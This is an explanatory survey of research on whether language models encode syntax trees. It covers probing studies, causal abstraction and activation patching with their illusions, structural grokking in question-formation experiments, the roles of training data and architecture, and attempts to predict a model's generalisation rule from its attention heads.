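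Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. With a probe that learns to predict whole trees, accuracy on links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that used only the words and their positions. The structural probe did worse. They scored it by the correlation between predicted and true distances, and compared its score with that from guessing the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this guess fell from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

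The probes had clearly been using meaning, so earlier studies overstated how much structure they found. It is less clear what the models encode. The probes were trained on real words and may depend on clues that nonce words lack, so probes trained on nonce sentences might recover more structure. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not have enough nonce words to test this, and they decline to draw a conclusion about the models.

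They also point out that these trees capture only part of syntax, because the links have no directions and no labels such as "subject". A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind, but over a billion if each link has a direction and one of 36 labels. A later method, the Polar Probe, predicts both directions and labels, and *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as an extension of Hewitt and Manning's method.

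### Do better trees go with better grammar?

If models use the trees that probes recover, one might expect models with more accurate trees to be better at grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, checked this in 32 models with up to 8 billion weights, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and RoBERTa. They trained three probes on each model: the structural probe, a variant that rotates and rescales the activations, and one that predicts which word each word depends on. They then used the probes on the grammatical sentence in each BLiMP pair, and fitted a straight line across the models:

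BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe accuracy + error

| Probe | Slope β₁ | *p*-value | Adjusted *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotation and rescaling | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

Adjusted *R*² is roughly the share of the differences between models that the probe explains, and it can fall slightly below zero when the probe explains nothing. The best probe explained only about 5%, and no slope was statistically significant. For subject-verb agreement, where one would most expect a tree to help, the slopes were slightly negative.

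Only one of the 13 broader types of grammar in BLiMP, the agreement of words like "themselves" with the noun they refer to, had a significant relationship with any of the syntax probes. But a control probe that Agarwal and colleagues trained to recover similarity of meaning between words with the same part of speech also significantly predicted how well models handled irregular word forms (*p* = 0.009), and the two should be unrelated. An isolated correlation is therefore weak evidence that models use the syntax a probe finds.

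They also looked at individual sentences, such as "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", which BLiMP pairs with a version ending "aggravates Nina". The key link here is between "prints" and "aggravate". In three of the four sets of pairs they examined, the probe's success at finding the key link matched the model's success on the pair only 40% to 60% of the time for most models, about as often as two coin tosses would match.

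This is good evidence against using a probe's score to measure how well a model has learned grammar. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that tests of behaviour are still the gold standard. But the result doesn't show that models don't use syntax trees. With only 32 models, the test could easily miss a modest relationship. A model might also need only a few of a tree's links to choose a verb, while the probe's overall score counts all of them.

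The test of individual links also has a problem with timing. A model that reads from left to right chooses between "aggravate" and "aggravates" using its activations at "vase". The probe measures the distance between "prints" and "aggravate" partly from the activations at "aggravate", which the model computes only after reading the verb. The link could therefore be missing when the model chooses the verb and present once it has read it, or the reverse.

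Graichen and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their review. Probing studies report success about equally often for all types of grammar, even though models are much better at some types than at others. Neither comparison can establish whether a model uses a tree, because neither involves changing anything inside the model. Agarwal and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment in which Tucker, Qian and Levy altered the information that a probe had identified inside models. The models' predictions sometimes changed as expected, but the effect varied with the model and the probe.

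### Testing a whole algorithm

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sets out a stricter test of whether a network uses a structure. A researcher first writes down an algorithm that the network might be following and pairs each intermediate step with some part of the network's activations. The researcher then performs an interchange intervention, which is activation patching done on the algorithm and the network together. The researcher runs both on a base input, replaces one intermediate value in each with its value from a source input, and checks whether the two still give the same output.

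Causal abstraction is the standard for saying that the network implements the algorithm. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm. For every input *x* and every intervention *I* on the network,

τ(network's result on *x* after *I*) = algorithm's result on τ(*x*) after τ(*I*)

Real networks rarely meet this condition exactly. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the usual measure of how close they come is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the percentage of interventions for which the two outputs match.

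Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test with a tiny network that computes "*p* and *q*", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden units:

*H*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*

*H*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

output = *H*₁ + *H*₂ − 1.8

An output above zero means "true". Suppose a researcher proposes that *H*₁ stores *p* and *H*₂ stores *q*. The base input is *p* = 0, *q* = 1, and the source is *p* = 1, *q* = 1. In the algorithm, replacing *p* with its source value gives "true and true", which is true. In the network, *H*₁ takes its source value of 0.60 and *H*₂ stays at 0.94, so the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means false. The proposal fails because the two results differ, even though the network gets all four combinations of *p* and *q* right.

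The swap fails because each unit mixes *p* and *q*. Rotating the pair (*H*₁, *H*₂) by 20 degrees recovers *p* and *q* exactly, and swapping *p* then gives the right output. Neuron ablations, which treat each neuron separately, could easily miss this arrangement. Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search, which learns the rotation by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment also used to train the network.

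One network judged whether two pairs of objects were both matched or both mismatched, which is a small hierarchical task. The algorithm that first compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results had an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on this network. A second test used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when a single word differs, such as "dog" and "mammal". An algorithm with one intermediate variable, for whether the first word implies the second, also scored 100%. But closer inspection showed that the activations aligned with this variable held the two words separately and not the relation between them, so even a perfect score can leave open what a network has represented.

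### A direction the model does not normally use

Patching a learned direction in the activations can change the model's answer even though the model doesn't ordinarily use that direction. Makelov and colleagues (2024) call this an interpretability illusion.

Suppose a model has three relevant numbers when it reaches the verb. The first, *c*, is 1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, and the model uses it to choose the verb. The second, *a*, always has the same value as *c*, but no later layer reads it. The third, *d*, is 0 for every normal sentence, although later layers would react if it weren't. The model picks the plural verb when

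*c* + 2*d* > 0

A researcher now patches from a plural source into a singular base, but only along the diagonal direction in which *a* and *d* increase together. The pair (*a*, *d*) is (−1, 0) in the base and (1, 0) in the source. The difference is (2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (1, 1). The patch therefore moves the base to (0, 1). With *d* now at 1, the score rises from −1 to 1 and the model switches to the plural verb.

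The patch combined a value that the model ignores with one that it never varies, and pushed the activations into a state that no sentence produces. It therefore doesn't show where the model stores grammatical number, although it appears to. Distributed alignment search is prone to this error because it looks for any direction that changes the output. Splitting the direction reveals the problem in this example, since patching *a* or *d* alone has no effect, and neither does replacing both completely. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that other researchers have replied to some criticisms of this type, then adds a more general one.

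### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones. Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers may use any reversible map, however complicated, essentially any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The proof's main further assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that in every layer some activations lead to each possible output. An unrestricted map can then work like a lookup table. It can identify the inputs behind the activations in a swap and send the result to activations that produce the output the algorithm requires.

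They showed that this can happen in practice with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million weights. They used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Only the two largest models learned the task. Yet with a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy was perfect for models of every size before training, when their weights were still random. In the largest model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only at about step 3,000.

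A linear map, by contrast, came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own. The result therefore seriously weakens claims that rest on very flexible maps, but has much less force against those that use rotations, which are linear. Flexible maps also had limits in practice. In the task with two pairs of objects, accuracy for an algorithm that copies the first object stayed at about 50% with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to their non-linear map being too small.

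They call the remaining problem a dilemma because some networks seem to encode information non-linearly. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss this information, but there is no agreed limit on how complex a non-linear map can be. The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. The experiments tested the map on new prompts, but these had the same form as the prompts used to fit it.

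Another option is to commit in advance to a particular form of encoding. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose one in which each word is a "filler" that the model combines with a "role", such as subject:

activations ≈ *W*(Σ filler ⊗ role) + *b*

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, *W* is a fitted matrix and *b* a fitted constant. "The actor will see the chef" becomes actor ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + chef ⊗ object. When fitted to three language models with 8 to 20 billion weights, this formula explained over 60% of the variation in their activations at the full stop. Zhang and McCoy derived probes and activation patches from the formula, and these worked about as well as the usual versions. Deriving both from one formula gives researchers less freedom to fit what they hope to find. However,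 all their English sentences had the form "the … will … the …", so the subject was always the second word, and a role for "second word" would fit as well as one for "subject".

### Controls for a convincing claim

To show that a model uses a syntax tree, an intervention should produce an answer that surface rules would not. Suppose the proposed algorithm first records which noun is the head of the subject and then looks up whether that noun is plural. A researcher could take these two prompts:

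- Base: "The man with the keys", which needs "is"
- Source: "The cabinets' key", which also needs "is"

In the source, the head is the second noun. If the researcher copies only the record of which noun is the head into the base, the model should make the verb agree with the base's second noun, "keys", and answer "are". Neither prompt gives that answer by itself. If the copied activation carries the source's grammatical number, the answer stays "is", because "key" is singular. It also stays "is" if the model follows the first noun, or the first noun that doesn't come after a preposition. Both rules pick the first noun in the source, "cabinets", so the copied record would point to the first noun in the base, "man".

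A failure would be hard to interpret, because a model could mark the head in some way that doesn't depend on its place among the nouns. A success would be impressive but would need several checks. The activations should come from before the verb, when the model makes its choice. The researcher should choose the type of map in advance, preferably a linear one, fit it on other constructions with ordinary words, and test it on this one with nonce words. The same procedure should fail on an untrained copy of the model, and on the trained model when the map is fitted to sentences in which a random noun is labelled as the head. Patching the whole activation at the same place, and the separate parts of the learned direction, would help rule out the illusion that Makelov and colleagues describe.

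The researcher should also fit a separate map for each rival linear rule, with the same flexibility and training sentences, because a high score for the tree is weak evidence that the model uses it if "agree with the first noun" scores just as high. A linear rule with an extra clause for possessives would pass this test, so the researcher would need to repeat it on constructions chosen after writing down the rival rules.

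## Which rule a model learns when a hierarchical and a linear rule both fit

It is hard to show that a trained language model isn't using a linear rule, partly because nobody knows exactly what it learned from which training sentences. Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by training a small model from scratch on sentences that fit a hierarchical and a linear rule equally well. They then test it on sentences for which the two rules give different answers.

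The usual example is the English yes/no question. To turn "My walrus does move" into "Does my walrus move?", a speaker moves the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. If the sentence has two auxiliaries, the speaker moves the one in the main clause. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions that would teach them this, and must therefore be born with a bias towards hierarchical rules. Other linguists dispute his claim about what children hear.

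### The question-formation experiment

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, placed neural networks in the situation Chomsky described. The sentences came from a small grammar with 75 words. The network had to either copy each sentence or turn it into a question, depending on the marker that followed it.

| | Sentence | Move the main clause's auxiliary | Move the first auxiliary |
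|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The newts do see my yak who does fly | Do the newts see my yak who does fly? | Do the newts see my yak who does fly? |
| Test | The newts who don't fly do see my yak | Do the newts who don't fly see my yak? | Don't the newts who fly do see my yak? |

In the training sentence, the relative clause "who does fly" comes at the end, so the main clause's auxiliary is also the first one. In the test sentence, the relative clause is inside the subject, so the first auxiliary belongs to the relative clause. The training data include sentences like the test sentence only as sentences to copy, never as questions.

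The networks often garbled the rest of the question, so McCoy and colleagues scored only its first word. A network that follows the linear rule scores 0% on this measure, not 50%. A high score is less conclusive, because a network could also produce "do" for the test sentence above by following the rule "move the first auxiliary that doesn't come right after 'who'".

A second task was to put past-tense sentences into the present. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb becomes "swims" if it agrees with its subject and "swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun.

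Among ordinary recurrent networks, LSTMs scored 5% or less on the question task, while a GRU, a simpler relative, scored 78% with one type of attention. None of these networks scored above 4% on the tense task. Only a network built around the correct syntax tree of each sentence did well on both tasks, scoring 99% on questions and 94% on tense. When McCoy and colleagues gave it incorrect trees, its scores fell to 5% and 7%. They concluded that learning syntax as people do may require syntactic structure in the network itself.

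### Longer training changed the result

Early work on transformers seemed to confirm this. Petty and Frank (2021) and Mueller and colleagues (2022) reported accuracies below 20% on these tests, but they stopped training once accuracy levelled off on new sentences of the types seen in training. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, instead trained for 300,000 steps, using models of 2 to 10 layers and ten random starts for each depth.

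At the best depth, average accuracy on the test questions rose from just under 40%, when the earlier studies would have stopped training, to just under 90% by the end. On the tense task it rose from just under 50% to just under 80%. Murty and colleagues call this late improvement structural grokking. Most runs at intermediate depths eventually passed 80%, but few or none of the shallowest and deepest models did. The earlier studies used either one to three layers or twelve, so depth may explain part of their failure.

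Murty and colleagues also measured how well a tree-shaped computation could approximate what each transformer does internally. The approximation was closest at the depth that generalised best, but the best-fitting trees came to resemble correct syntax in all the models, including the ones that failed. A researcher could therefore recover a good syntax tree from a model that still moves the wrong auxiliary.

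### Structural and classic grokking

The name comes from an effect that Power and colleagues described in 2022, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to answer new ones. The network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock is an example. The two effects look alike on a graph, but the model starts from a different place in each:

| | Training examples | New examples of the same kind | New kinds of sentence |
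|---|---|---|---|
| Classic grokking, before | right | wrong | – |
| Classic grokking, after | right | right | – |
| Structural grokking, before | right | right | wrong |
| Structural grokking, after | right | right | right |

In classic grokking, a model moves from memorisation to a general rule, whereas in structural grokking it replaces one general rule, such as "move the first auxiliary", with another. Murty and colleagues describe their result as a shift from memorisation to generalisation, which is misleading because their models could already form questions from sentences they had never seen.

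*Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers* (2025) reports that transformers trained on artificial sequences with a nested structure first memorise, then succeed on new sequences of the same kind, and finally succeed on new combinations of rules.

Findings about one kind of grokking may not apply to the other. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) attributes most of the delay in classic grokking to a period when memorised answers in the MLP block leave the attention heads with little signal to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation for structural grokking, where the model isn't relying on memorised answers. Depth also affects the two kinds differently. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), classic grokking occurred in four of five 2-layer networks, none of five 4-layer networks and three of five 8-layer networks. The 8-layer networks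 were also wider and had extra connections to stabilise training, so depth alone may not explain that pattern.

### The effect of predicting every word

Long training wasn't the only difference between the transformers that succeeded and the ones that failed. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, noticed that Murty's team had trained language models, which learn to predict every token:

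loss = −Σ log *p*(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

The sentence "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" and its question form total 21 tokens, counting punctuation and the marker. A language model learns from all 21, whereas the sequence-to-sequence models in the earlier studies learned only from the ten tokens of the question.

Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, including German questions and passive sentences. Nearly every model was close to perfect on new sentences of the training types, but only language modelling also led to high accuracy on the test sentences in all five tasks. Models trained with this objective averaged about 75% on English questions and on tense, with some runs reaching 100%. A GRU also learned the hierarchical rule for questions when trained as a language model, but not when trained as a sequence-to-sequence model. The failures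 in 2020 were therefore due at least partly to the training objective, and a network doesn't need built-in trees to learn this rule.

The training objective doesn't fully determine the rule, though. With one alternative to language modelling, the model processes the sentence as a language model does but learns only from the output. On German questions and passives, models trained this way did as well as those trained with language modelling. With 12 layers, they also reached 100% on English questions in three of five runs.

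### Two rules in one network

Ahuja and colleagues then looked for both rules inside a single model by switching off attention heads. After 15,000 training steps, the model got 30% of the test questions right. One search kept the heads that helped on 100 of the test questions, and the remaining network scored 100%. They also searched for heads that gave right answers on the training data and wrong ones on the test questions. This network scored 0% on the test questions but still 100% on the training types, as the linear rule predicts.

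The linear network could be found from about step 6,000 and the hierarchical one from about step 9,000, when the full model still scored only 5%. Both usually remained at the end of training.

Two controls make it unlikely that the searches created the rules they found, which was possible because the searches used the test questions. When Ahuja and colleagues added training questions that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a linear network, even after trying 128 search settings. They also could no longer find a hierarchical network after adding questions that fit only the linear rule.

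This is some of the best evidence that a model can contain both a hierarchical and a linear mechanism and that researchers can separate them, which supports the idea that a model is a mixture of mechanisms. But the method works only for rules the researcher has thought of. In models with one attention head per layer, the searches found neither rule on average, although those models scored about 70% on the test questions by following some rule that nobody has identified.

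### Are hierarchical grammars simpler?

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a model may abandon "move the first auxiliary" because the hierarchical rule, though it seems more complicated, is simpler once the model has to predict whole sentences. A grammar with phrases can describe a noun phrase once and reuse that description wherever one occurs, while a linear grammar has to repeat the description for each position.

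They tested this with Bayes' rule:

*p*(grammar | data) ∝ *p*(data | grammar) × *p*(grammar)

The last term is higher for simpler grammars, and each extra category or rule at least halves it. They wrote a hierarchical and a linear grammar for subject-verb agreement and compared them with two extremes. One extreme lists every sentence type in the data, where a sentence type is a sequence such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". The other lets any type of word follow any other. The table gives logarithms of the probabilities, so the number closest to zero is best.

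| Grammar | Simplicity (120 types) | Fit (120 types) | Total (120 types) | Total (12 types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List of types | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Anything goes | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the linear grammar fits the data slightly better, but the hierarchical grammar is so much simpler that it rates far higher on fit and simplicity combined. Transformers trained on these sentences chose the verb that agrees with the subject nearly 100% of the time. With only 12 types, the grammar with no agreement rule rates highest, and the transformers chose the agreeing verb about 50% of the time.

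The subject was also the first noun in these tests, so a model could get every main verb right by making it agree with the first noun. Ahuja and colleagues therefore checked every verb in each sentence. The first-noun rule gets all the verbs right in only 33% of sentences, and the transformers did substantially better.

The match between the grammar scores and the transformers' behaviour is suggestive, but it rests on two datasets and one task. The larger dataset also included relative clauses, which the smaller one lacked, so the transformers may have responded to those clauses rather than to the overall simplicity of the grammar.

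### Sentence types and variety

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, found that relative clauses inside the subject, as in "The newts who don't fly do see my yak", strongly affect whether a model learns the hierarchical rule for questions. Linguists call this structure centre embedding. The study kept the training questions the same and changed only the sentences that the model had to copy, with 50 random starts for each version. All 50 runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule when none of the copied sentences had centre embedding, while most runs learned it when all of them did.

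The original training data were therefore less neutral than they seem. They fit both rules for questions, but they also contained many examples of verbs agreeing with their subjects across an intervening clause. But the copied sentences never show which auxiliary to move, so the models still had to extend what they had learned from statements to questions.

Centre embedding had a similar effect on the tense task. When only 5% of the training sentences had it, most runs did worse than chance on test sentences with a prepositional phrase after the subject. When the share was closer to 50%, most runs succeeded on both kinds of test sentence.

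Many runs never settled on a rule. Qin and colleagues measured this by checking accuracy on the test questions every 2,000 steps and averaging the size of the changes:

instability = (1/number of checks) × Σ |accuracy now − accuracy at the previous check|

A run that keeps switching between 20% and 80% has an instability of about 0.6, and one that stays at 100% has an instability of 0. The stable runs all ended at either 0% or 100%. With a mixture of sentence types, two runs that differed only in their random start could follow opposite rules, although both were perfect on ordinary sentences. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examines whether attention heads reveal which rule a model has learned.

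The variety of the training sentences also mattered. Qin and colleagues varied the number of different syntax trees among 50,000 centre-embedded sentences, without changing the total number of sentences:

| Different trees | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable, but the model handles only structures it has seen |
| 5 to 20 | Unstable |
| 50 or more | Stable, with the hierarchical rule |

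The same three stages appeared when 99% of the copied sentences had no centre embedding, except that high variety then led to the linear rule. Variety therefore makes a model more likely to settle on some general rule, and the type of sentence influences which one.

In the first stage, which Qin and colleagues call memorisation, the models could form questions from sentences with new words as long as the structure was familiar. They were doing something closer to matching a sentence template, not memorising sentences verbatim.

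Their results also suggest why structural grokking takes so long. It happens when some training sentences favour one rule and some favour the other. Without that conflict, the models learned a rule straight away. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports something similar for tasks that combine separate facts. With enough examples of these combinations, models whose training stopped as soon as they had learned the training data did as well as models trained until they grokked.

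### Data or architecture

A model's preference for one rule depends on both its training data and its architecture. DuSell and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* that someone could always design a learner that ignores any hints in the data. Changing one factor while holding the other fixed is more useful than asking which is solely responsible. Qin and colleagues changed only the data, and the same transformer learned the hierarchical rule from some datasets and the linear rule from others, so the transformer has no fixed preference for hierarchy.

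DuSell and Cotterell changed the transformer architecture by adding a stack, a form of memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits nested clauses. The best version gave the complete question produced by the hierarchical rule an average probability of 32%, compared with the 0% typical of earlier work, but it still favoured the linear rule on the tense task. The transformer without a stack favoured the hierarchical rule on German questions and passives. On English questions, it favoured the hierarchical rule's first word but the linear rule's complete sentence, so first-word scores can make a model look more hierarchical than it is.

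Built-in structure can also have little effect. In *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, Ginn (2024) tested a transformer whose attention is meant to stay within phrases that grow from layer to layer. It detected agreement errors only slightly better than an ordinary transformer did.

Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, argue more broadly that data matters. They trained identical transformers on two artificial languages. In one, each word depended only on the few words before it. The other had nested phrases, and each document had its own preferred vocabulary. Only the model trained on the nested language developed induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next. A structural probe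 recovered about 90% of the syntax-tree links from that model's middle layers. OLMo-1B, a language model trained on real text, also developed induction heads.

This shows that data can determine which mechanisms a transformer develops, but Rohweder and colleagues did not test which rule a model learns when two rules fit. In the nested language, looking far back in a document also helped the model predict words, because earlier words revealed the document's vocabulary. Induction heads may have developed for that reason and not because phrases were nested. A smaller experiment has the same limitation, because its "hierarchy" was a hidden topic shared by all segments of a sequence.

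The researchers also found that, in models trained on hierarchical data, later layers often compensated when an earlier component was disabled. A component can therefore be important even if ablating it changes little.

Training on real text tests more directly whether transformers need evidence for hierarchy. For *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) removed deeply nested sentences, and sentences with a noun between subject and verb, from English Wikipedia. A model with GPT-2 small's design, trained on the remaining text, chose the right verb in 56% of the main test pairs, where chance is 50%. When half of the sentences in the first stage of training contained the missing evidence, accuracy rose to 61%. The 56% average is too close to chance to show whether the first model had learned the linear rule or no consistent rule. Either way, the architecture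 and training objective did not produce a strong hierarchical rule without supporting evidence in the data.

The models' learning was tied to particular words. In another version of the experiment, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave every English word a new code in the second stage, so the model had to relearn the same language with a new vocabulary. They froze the transformer's layers, which preserved any rule it had learned. The benefit of the earlier evidence fell from 5.5 percentage points to 0.8, but keeping 1,000 of the old codes restored it. An abstract rule about subjects and verbs should have survived the change, unless the model could not tell which new codes were nouns and which were verbs.

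### From small models to large ones

Researchers control everything a small model learns from, so they can remove one kind of sentence, train 50 copies and see what changes. This gives much stronger evidence of cause than comparing finished models. These experiments show that an ordinary transformer can learn a hierarchical rule for forming questions without seeing a question that requires it.

These experiments are a poor guide to how often large models rely on linear rules. Ahuja and colleagues' transformers had 12 to 25 million weights, and on four of the five tasks they were trained on the same 100,000 examples 24 times. Large models are trained on far more varied text, which should favour general rules, according to Qin and colleagues' results. Many also have dozens of layers, so even if intermediate depth works best for them too, the best number of layers would have to be different.

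The largest difference is that a pretrained model has seen sentences that separate the two rules. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) reports that questions of this kind make up 0.22% of its corpus of mostly spoken English. Even at 0.1%, a billion sentences would include a million of them. A large model that forms these questions correctly may have learned to do so from examples, so its success is not evidence of a preference for hierarchy.

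Pretraining seems to affect which rule a model later learns. Ahuja and colleagues report that *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023) found that models pretrained on Wikipedia or on speech to children tended to learn the hierarchical rule from ambiguous examples, and that they needed far less text when it was speech to children. But Ginn found that pretraining didn't always have this effect.

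To find out which rule a large model would learn without direct evidence, researchers would have to retrain it on text without the sentences that distinguish the two rules. One run would not be enough, because Qin and colleagues' models sometimes learned opposite rules from the same data. For a leading model, researchers would have to pay for several full training runs.

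## Whether a model's internals can predict the rule it follows on new inputs

Qin and colleagues found that two models can form every ordinary question correctly yet follow opposite rules. A researcher who doesn't know the candidate rules can't write a sentence that tells those rules apart, and would have to work out the model's rule from its activations on ordinary inputs. Victoria Li and colleagues tried this, mostly with strings of parentheses, in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*

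### Counting and nesting

The model's task is to accept or reject a string of parentheses. Let *o*(*j*) be the number of opening parentheses among the first *j* symbols, and *c*(*j*) the number of closing ones. A string of *n* symbols passes the counting rule if

*o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*)

It passes the nesting rule if it also satisfies

*o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) for every *j* from 1 to *n*

The second condition means that no parenthesis closes before a matching one has opened. "(())" passes both rules and "()))" fails both, but "())(" separates them:

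| Position *j* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opened so far, *o*(*j*) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closed so far, *c*(*j*) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The counting rule accepts this string because it has two opening and two closing parentheses, but the nesting rule rejects it because closing parentheses outnumber opening ones by the third symbol.

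Half of the training strings passed both rules and half failed both, so either rule was enough for a perfect score. The test used 1,000 strings like "())(". A model that follows the counting rule accepts them all and scores 0%, while one that follows the nesting rule rejects them all and scores 100%.

A high score does not prove that a model represents hierarchy, since a model that rejected anything unusual would also score 100%. With only one kind of parenthesis, a model can also follow the nesting rule without representing any unit inside another. It can keep a running count of unclosed parentheses and check that the count never falls below zero.

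Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers on this task, each with one to three layers and at most about 150,000 weights. They varied the number of layers and heads, the random starting weights, the order of the data, and the strength of weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kinds. They also studied 79 larger models, with about 19 million weights each, trained on the question-formation task. All of these handled ordinary questions perfectly, and they differed almost only in their random seeds.

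### Behaviour on unfamiliar strings

When Li and colleagues grouped the parenthesis models by their answers to the test strings, one group accepted nearly all of the strings and another rejected most of them. The question-formation models also split into a linear and a hierarchical group. Li and colleagues conclude that a model either follows a rule or doesn't, with little in between, but the parenthesis models' scores don't divide that clearly. Of the 270 models, 66 followed the counting rule on every test string, while only 28 rejected at least 90% of the strings and three rejected them all.

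A third group, of 18 one-layer models, accepted a string only if its first symbol was "(". These models would accept "())(" just because it starts with "(". On familiar strings, this heuristic classifies every valid string correctly but only half of the invalid ones, so its overall accuracy is 75%. Models that scored 99% on those strings can't have been relying on it there, so they must have used it only on unfamiliar strings.

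Li and colleagues trained all 18 of these models without weight decay, while every one-layer model they trained with weight decay learned the counting rule. They suspect that the heuristic is left over from early training, because many of the one-layer models that learned to count had passed through a stage with the same test score. Without weight decay to remove it, an early heuristic can apparently persist with no detectable effect on familiar inputs.

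### Attention heads that track nesting

To look for signs of the rule, Li and colleagues measured each head's attention from the end-of-string marker, where the model gives its answer. They call a position a violation if more parentheses have closed than opened by that point. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates its attention to violations from its attention to all other positions. A head is hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

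Nearly all the hierarchical heads found on familiar strings belong to two types. A violation-detecting head always attends more to violations. A sign-matching head attends more to violations only if the last symbol is a violation, and otherwise attends more to the other positions. In the familiar string "())(((", the only violation is the third symbol, so a violation-detecting head gives it the most attention. A sign-matching head gives it the least, because the last symbol is not a violation.

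A hierarchical head on familiar strings was a good sign that a model would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the test strings. However, 32% of the models that rejected more than half had no such head. One-layer models had no hierarchical heads, and none of them learned the nesting rule.

For question formation, Li and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model writes the question. They found one in 59 of the 79 models. Of those 59, 76% favoured the hierarchical rule on the test sentences, and 85% of all the models that favoured this rule had such a head. These percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 models favoured the rule, so predicting that every model does would be right for 67% of them. Basing the prediction on whether a model has such a head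 raises that only to about 72%.

The test that Li and colleagues used to identify this head also doesn't show which rule the head follows. They used ordinary sentences, where a head that attends to the first auxiliary, as the linear rule requires, would pass the same test.

Li and colleagues also tried to predict the rule for parenthesis models they had not used to fit the predictor. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the last column, the new models had a combination of depth and weight decay that none of the models used for fitting had.

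| Predictor | New models, same settings | New models, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar models had already been tested, the training settings predicted a model's rule better than its internals did. The internals were useful when the settings were new. But general attention statistics defined without reference to nesting, such as the largest attention weight and the average position of the attention, predicted the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did. Attention on familiar strings evidently contains information about the rule, and a researcher can use it without understanding the heads.

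### Disabling the heads

Li and colleagues next tested whether the heads cause the behaviour they predict. They forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens, so that none could track violations. Models with violation-detecting heads became worse at rejecting the test strings, as expected if those heads help to apply the nesting rule. Models with sign-matching heads became better at it, so those heads had been interfering with the nesting rule, even though their presence predicts that a model will follow it. Disabling one head at a time gave the same pattern, as did replacing each head's attention with its average.

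This reversal depends on how the researchers classified the heads. It appeared when they classified them by behaviour on the unfamiliar test strings, where a quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings switch to favouring violations. When they classified heads by behaviour on familiar strings, disabling either type tended to lower nesting accuracy. The heads that a researcher could identify in advance therefore mostly support the rule. For question formation, disabling the heads changed average accuracy on the test sentences by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues describe the reversal as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

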